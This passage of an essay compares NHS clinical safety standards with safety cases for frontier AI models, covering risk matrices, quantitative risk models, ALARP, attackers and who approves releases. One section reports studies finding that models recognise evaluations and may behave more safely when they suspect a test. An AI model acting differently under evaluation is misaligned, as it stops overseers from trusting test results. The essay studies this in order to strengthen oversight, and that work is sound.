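Frontier AI safety cases also leave out ordinary harms. A company that builds a note-taking tool can define its intended use and analyse the risk that a note omits a patient's allergy. But when a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child, there is no such company or hospital between the model's developer and the parent to write a safety case.

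The NHS already has trouble with intended use. Felicity's hospital extended a system from adults to children, and the MHRA's rules can treat two note-taking tools with identical functions differently if they are advertised differently. Risk tiers, which NHS England is considering, could add to the problem. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the definitions in such schemes to avoid stricter rules, and that general-purpose systems don't fit easily into one category.

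### Abilities that testers find late

The NHS duty to identify "known and foreseeable" hazards is realistic when the clinicians in the workshop have seen similar software go wrong. But the developer of a frontier model may not know what the model can do even after training it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, so tests can understate its abilities.

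Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of seeing no successes, while someone who makes 1,000 has a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

Past incidents are a limited guide. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention, and they cannot include kinds of accident that have never happened.

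A developer can still plan for what it doesn't know by adding "the model has a dangerous ability that our tests missed" to its hazard log. The controls might include releasing the model to a small group first, monitoring how they use it, and repeating the tests whenever better tools appear.

The developer could also leave a safety margin. If new tools raised earlier models' scores by 15 points in the year after release, it could set its limit 15 points below the score it considers dangerous. The margin would be too small if next year's tools raised scores by more than that.

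These measures help only if the developer can act on what it learns. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although customers will object. Once it has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, so the safety case for an open-weight model has to rely almost entirely on evidence from before release.

The NHS has struggled to find late-emerging hazards even in simple software. Some of the errors in QRISK2, a single-purpose calculator, went back seven years.

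### A few deaths and a million deaths get the same score

PRSB's matrix gives two deaths and 200 deaths the same severity rating because its top level has no upper limit. Its lowest likelihood level has no lower limit. The table applies the matrix to four invented hazards. The matrix doesn't define its likelihood levels in numbers, so each hazard's likelihood level is a judgement.

| Invented hazard | Deaths if it happens | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Position on the matrix | Score |
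|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dosing fault kills several patients | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0003 | Catastrophic, very low | 3 |
| A model helps somebody start a pandemic | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Catastrophic, very low | 3 |
| The same pandemic, with far better safeguards | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | Catastrophic, very low | 3 |
| A records fault kills one patient | 1 | 6 in 10 | 0.6 | Major, high | 4 |

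Expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen) are more than 300,000 times higher for the first pandemic risk than for the dosing fault, but both score 3. Better safeguards make the pandemic 100,000 times less likely without changing its score.

The records fault scores 4, a worse score than the pandemic's, although it is expected to cause less than a hundredth as many deaths. Under PRSB's criteria, the records fault is unacceptable, while the pandemic risk is acceptable if reducing it further is impractical.

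*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists both defects, range compression and risk inversion, among 24 problems with such matrices, and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, though written as guidance for people who use matrices, also calls the matrix "a coarse tool". Risk can vary 100-fold within a single cell when each likelihood and severity level covers a factor of ten, and it can vary without limit in PRSB's top severity level.

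Adding levels to the risk matrix would solve part of the problem. Extending the severity scale from three deaths to three million would take about six more columns, and extending the likelihood scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion would take about five more rows. The matrix would then have 110 cells, but the team would still need to know how likely a hazard is to place it in the right row.

In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can support such a small probability by testing components and calculating how their failures combine, but nobody has comparable data for estimating the chance that someone will start a pandemic with help from AI.

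### Putting numbers on an attack

Quantitative risk models are the most promising replacement for the NHS risk matrix. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which analysts choose representative scenarios, divide each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. The analysts then use test results to estimate how much a model changes each step, and combine the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out such a method for cyberattacks, using a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities).

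As a simplified example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from small companies by locking their files. Each attempt has to get through three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim £200,000, the ten successes cost victims £2 million a year.

Now suppose an AI model lets the criminals make 1,500 attempts and raises their chances at the first two steps to 60% and 30%. They would succeed 27 times, costing £5.4 million. The model would add £3.4 million a year to the harm, and the developer can test which safeguard would reduce that figure most.

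If each of the three estimated chances could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimated number of successes could be wrong by a factor of 27. Data from past attacks can narrow that range for extortion. For a pandemic or a model that escapes human control, analysts would have to rely heavily on expert opinion. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single number can give a false sense of precision.

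Even then, such a model is more useful than a score of 3, because a critic can see which estimate matters most and dispute it. The developer should publish the whole range rather than a single figure from the middle.

Developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold shows what a model can do, but not how likely harm is or how bad it would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance and recommended that the developer state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

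### ALARP when the possible loss is extreme

A developer can apply ALARP by putting a finite value on the loss, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the probability. For example, a safeguard that halves a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of the pandemic in the table would prevent an expected 50 deaths a year.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million and a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard even at £1 billion a year. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in a billion, the limit falls to £10,000. A developer that estimates that chance itself can therefore largely decide how much it has to spend.

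ALARP can also be stricter than developers might expect. Safehand points out that under *Edwards* an organisation can't defend itself by saying it couldn't afford a safety measure. A developer that refuses to delay a release because a competitor would overtake it makes a similar excuse.

Delay also deprives the public of any good the model would have done. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) includes the benefits of complex models, such as neural networks, in the calculation so that engineers can compare these models with the alternatives. This works for a network with one engineering job, because engineers can compare it with an older method, but a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, each with a different alternative.

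Many developers use a simpler comparison called marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be a competitor's model or the developer's own previous one. If each of five successive models adds 20% to the risk, every release looks like a small step, but the total risk after the fifth is about two and a half times the original. Ziosi and colleagues report concern about this "boiling frog" effect. PRSB's comparison with human transcription is also relative, but its baseline doesn't rise with each release.

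A better arrangement would start with a ceiling on risk and apply ALARP only below it. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A public body could set similar limits for frontier models, and much lower limits for events that could kill thousands.

The developer would have to use the high end of the plausible range of risk. If experts' estimates ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion, it would assume 1 in 10,000 until better evidence ruled that out. This would give developers a reason to look for evidence, but it could also block a safe model for years if the evidence was impossible to get.

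Climate and disaster planners deal with similar uncertainty by testing each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one best estimate. The same method could help a developer choose between releasing, restricting and delaying a model, though it is largely untested for frontier AI.

### People who look for the weak point

NHS hazard logs mainly cover accidents. Safehand's *Quick guide to SCCI 0129 and SCCI 0160* explains that the two standards have little to do with security, which other frameworks cover. Many of the worst hazards of a frontier model require someone who intends harm.

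A control that covers 99% of cases should stop about 99% of accidental errors if they occur at random. A doctor doesn't choose to make mistakes with the patients whose records have no photograph. But an attacker will look for the one account in 100 that has no filter, and may tell other people how to find it. So average coverage is a poor guide to how many attacks the control will stop.

Security specialists start by describing the attacker. A developer might claim that its safeguards would stop one person with £10,000, ordinary technical skills and six months of free time. It could then pay testers to act as this attacker and report how long the safeguards lasted. Such a claim is much better than an unknowable probability because people can test it. However, it gives no assurance against a better-funded attacker, such as a government.

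Combining security work with a safety case may be awkward. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them. Even so, a frontier developer's safety team can't leave attacks to another department, because for a hazard such as a jailbreak, the attack causes the harm.

The separation is also causing problems in the NHS. NHS England reports that its focus groups said the standards don't cover cybersecurity adequately, and it asks whether they should include specific requirements for it. One of its examples is a cyberattack that disables a system for three months. If a doctor can't see a patient's allergies, the danger to the patient is the same whether an attack or a faulty server caused the outage.

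### Models that recognise a test

The NHS standards require manufacturers to check that their controls work, which assumes that a product behaves the same way in a test as on the ward. This assumption failed at Felicity's hospital, which tested one version of its software and then used a rebuilt one. It could also fail for a frontier model even if nobody changes the software, because the model could detect the test and behave differently.

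Models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

Models also show signs of recognising tests without being asked to. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a developer that found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems on one coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations.

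It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots. Three open-weight models were less often unsafe in runs where their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. One of them was unsafe in 24% of those runs and 39% of the others. But the suspicion did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. An obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and make a model more careful, which could produce the gap even if suspicion had no effect.

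If suspicion did cause the whole gap, test results would depend on how often the model suspected a test. A model that was unsafe in 39% of runs in real use would be unsafe in 36% of test runs if it suspected a test in a fifth of them, and in only 24% if it suspected one every time. Tests could therefore understate the unsafe rate by more as models get better at recognising them, even if the models' behaviour in real use stayed the same.

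*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Developers can make tests more realistic, measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal workings so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had created the difference themselves and so knew what to look for.

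*The Evaluation Differential* recommends limiting claims to what the test can support. For example, a developer might report that a model refused harmful requests in a test but appeared to recognise that it was being tested a quarter of the time, instead of claiming that it refuses them in general. This is more honest, but it gives whoever approves the release less information on which to base the decision.

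None of these repairs is strong enough to support a safety case alone. A developer should also restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does, so that the safety case depends less on the model behaving well. The developer would still have to show that the model could not bypass those controls.

### Risks to people who never use the model

Under the NHS standards, a manufacturer can justify a risk to patients by showing that the same patients benefit clinically. A patient may accept a small risk of a prescribing error because the same system prevents other errors. With a frontier model, the developer earns money and its customers save time, but the victims of a pandemic or cyberattack that the model helped cause may never have used the model.

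If the developer simply added up benefits and harms, enough small time savings could outweigh a risk of death to strangers. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for effects on the public and for harms that are hard to measure. They also find that many frameworks include instructions to involve the people affected, but methods for doing so remain limited or little used.

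Feakins and colleagues want "relevant and affected stakeholders" to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and give regulators, users and developers as examples. Of these, only regulators could speak for people who never use the model. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for public input, for instance through panels that represent several groups.

One practical fix would be to set a separate limit on the risk to outsiders that could not be raised because other people benefit. The limit would have to cover the whole industry. If ten developers each had a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster each year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 100,000 per year. A regulator would therefore have to divide the total between companies, or lower each company's limit as more entered the market.

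A risk limit set by a national regulator would protect outsiders better than a developer's own weighing of benefits and risks. But a pandemic would spread across borders, and a national regulator has no mandate from people abroad. Countries would have to agree on a limit, which would be much harder than putting one in a national standard.

Even in the NHS, the person at risk is not always the one who benefits, and an average benefit can hide a group of patients for whom the product is dangerous. PRSB's list includes "risk to other patients" when a referral to the wrong department wastes resources. The sickest patients in the Boston study were less likely to have a photograph, so they got less protection. NHS England asks whether safety assessments should explicitly cover accessibility, and gives the example of pulse oximeters, which must work on all skin tones.

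### Approvers without a profession

If a Clinical Safety Officer approves a dangerous product, a tribunal can ask what a competent clinician would have done, drawing on a profession that trains its members and has long debated good practice. A tribunal for AI approvers could punish someone for lying, but would struggle to decide whether accepting a test with ten attempts instead of 1,000 was negligent.

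Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in other industries derive a system's safety requirements from established rules and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have. Registering the people who approve AI would make them accountable to someone, but it would not determine what they need to know.

Qualified people are also scarce. According to Ziosi and colleagues, only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations. Refusing to approve a model is harder for an AI specialist because they may have to look for work at one of the few other companies that build them, whereas a doctor who resigns from a software company over safety can go back to medicine.

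A developer could divide the approval between existing professions. A safety engineer would judge the argument, a security specialist would judge the safeguards, and a biologist would judge the evidence about biological weapons. This would be better than asking one person to understand everything. But somebody would still have to judge whether the tests predict how the model will behave in use, and no existing profession has that expertise.

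Ziosi and colleagues also list ways to make outside reviewers more independent. Developers could pay into a common fund, a regulator could assign reviewers in rotation, and reviewers could have a legal right to publish critical findings. These arrangements would reduce pressure from developers but not create more qualified reviewers. If there were only four and they rotated yearly, each would return to the same developer every four years.

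NHS England is reconsidering its rule on approvers, asking whether the standards should still require a Clinical Safety Officer and whether experienced people without professional registration should be allowed to take the role. Options include having a registered professional supervise them and requiring additional clinical safety training.

Having a chartered engineer supervise an AI specialist could work sooner than creating a new profession. The specialist would do the technical review, and the engineer would answer to a professional institution for the approval. The engineer could refuse approval unless the specialist explained each claim clearly. But the specialist may not know enough to explain claims about hidden misalignment that way.
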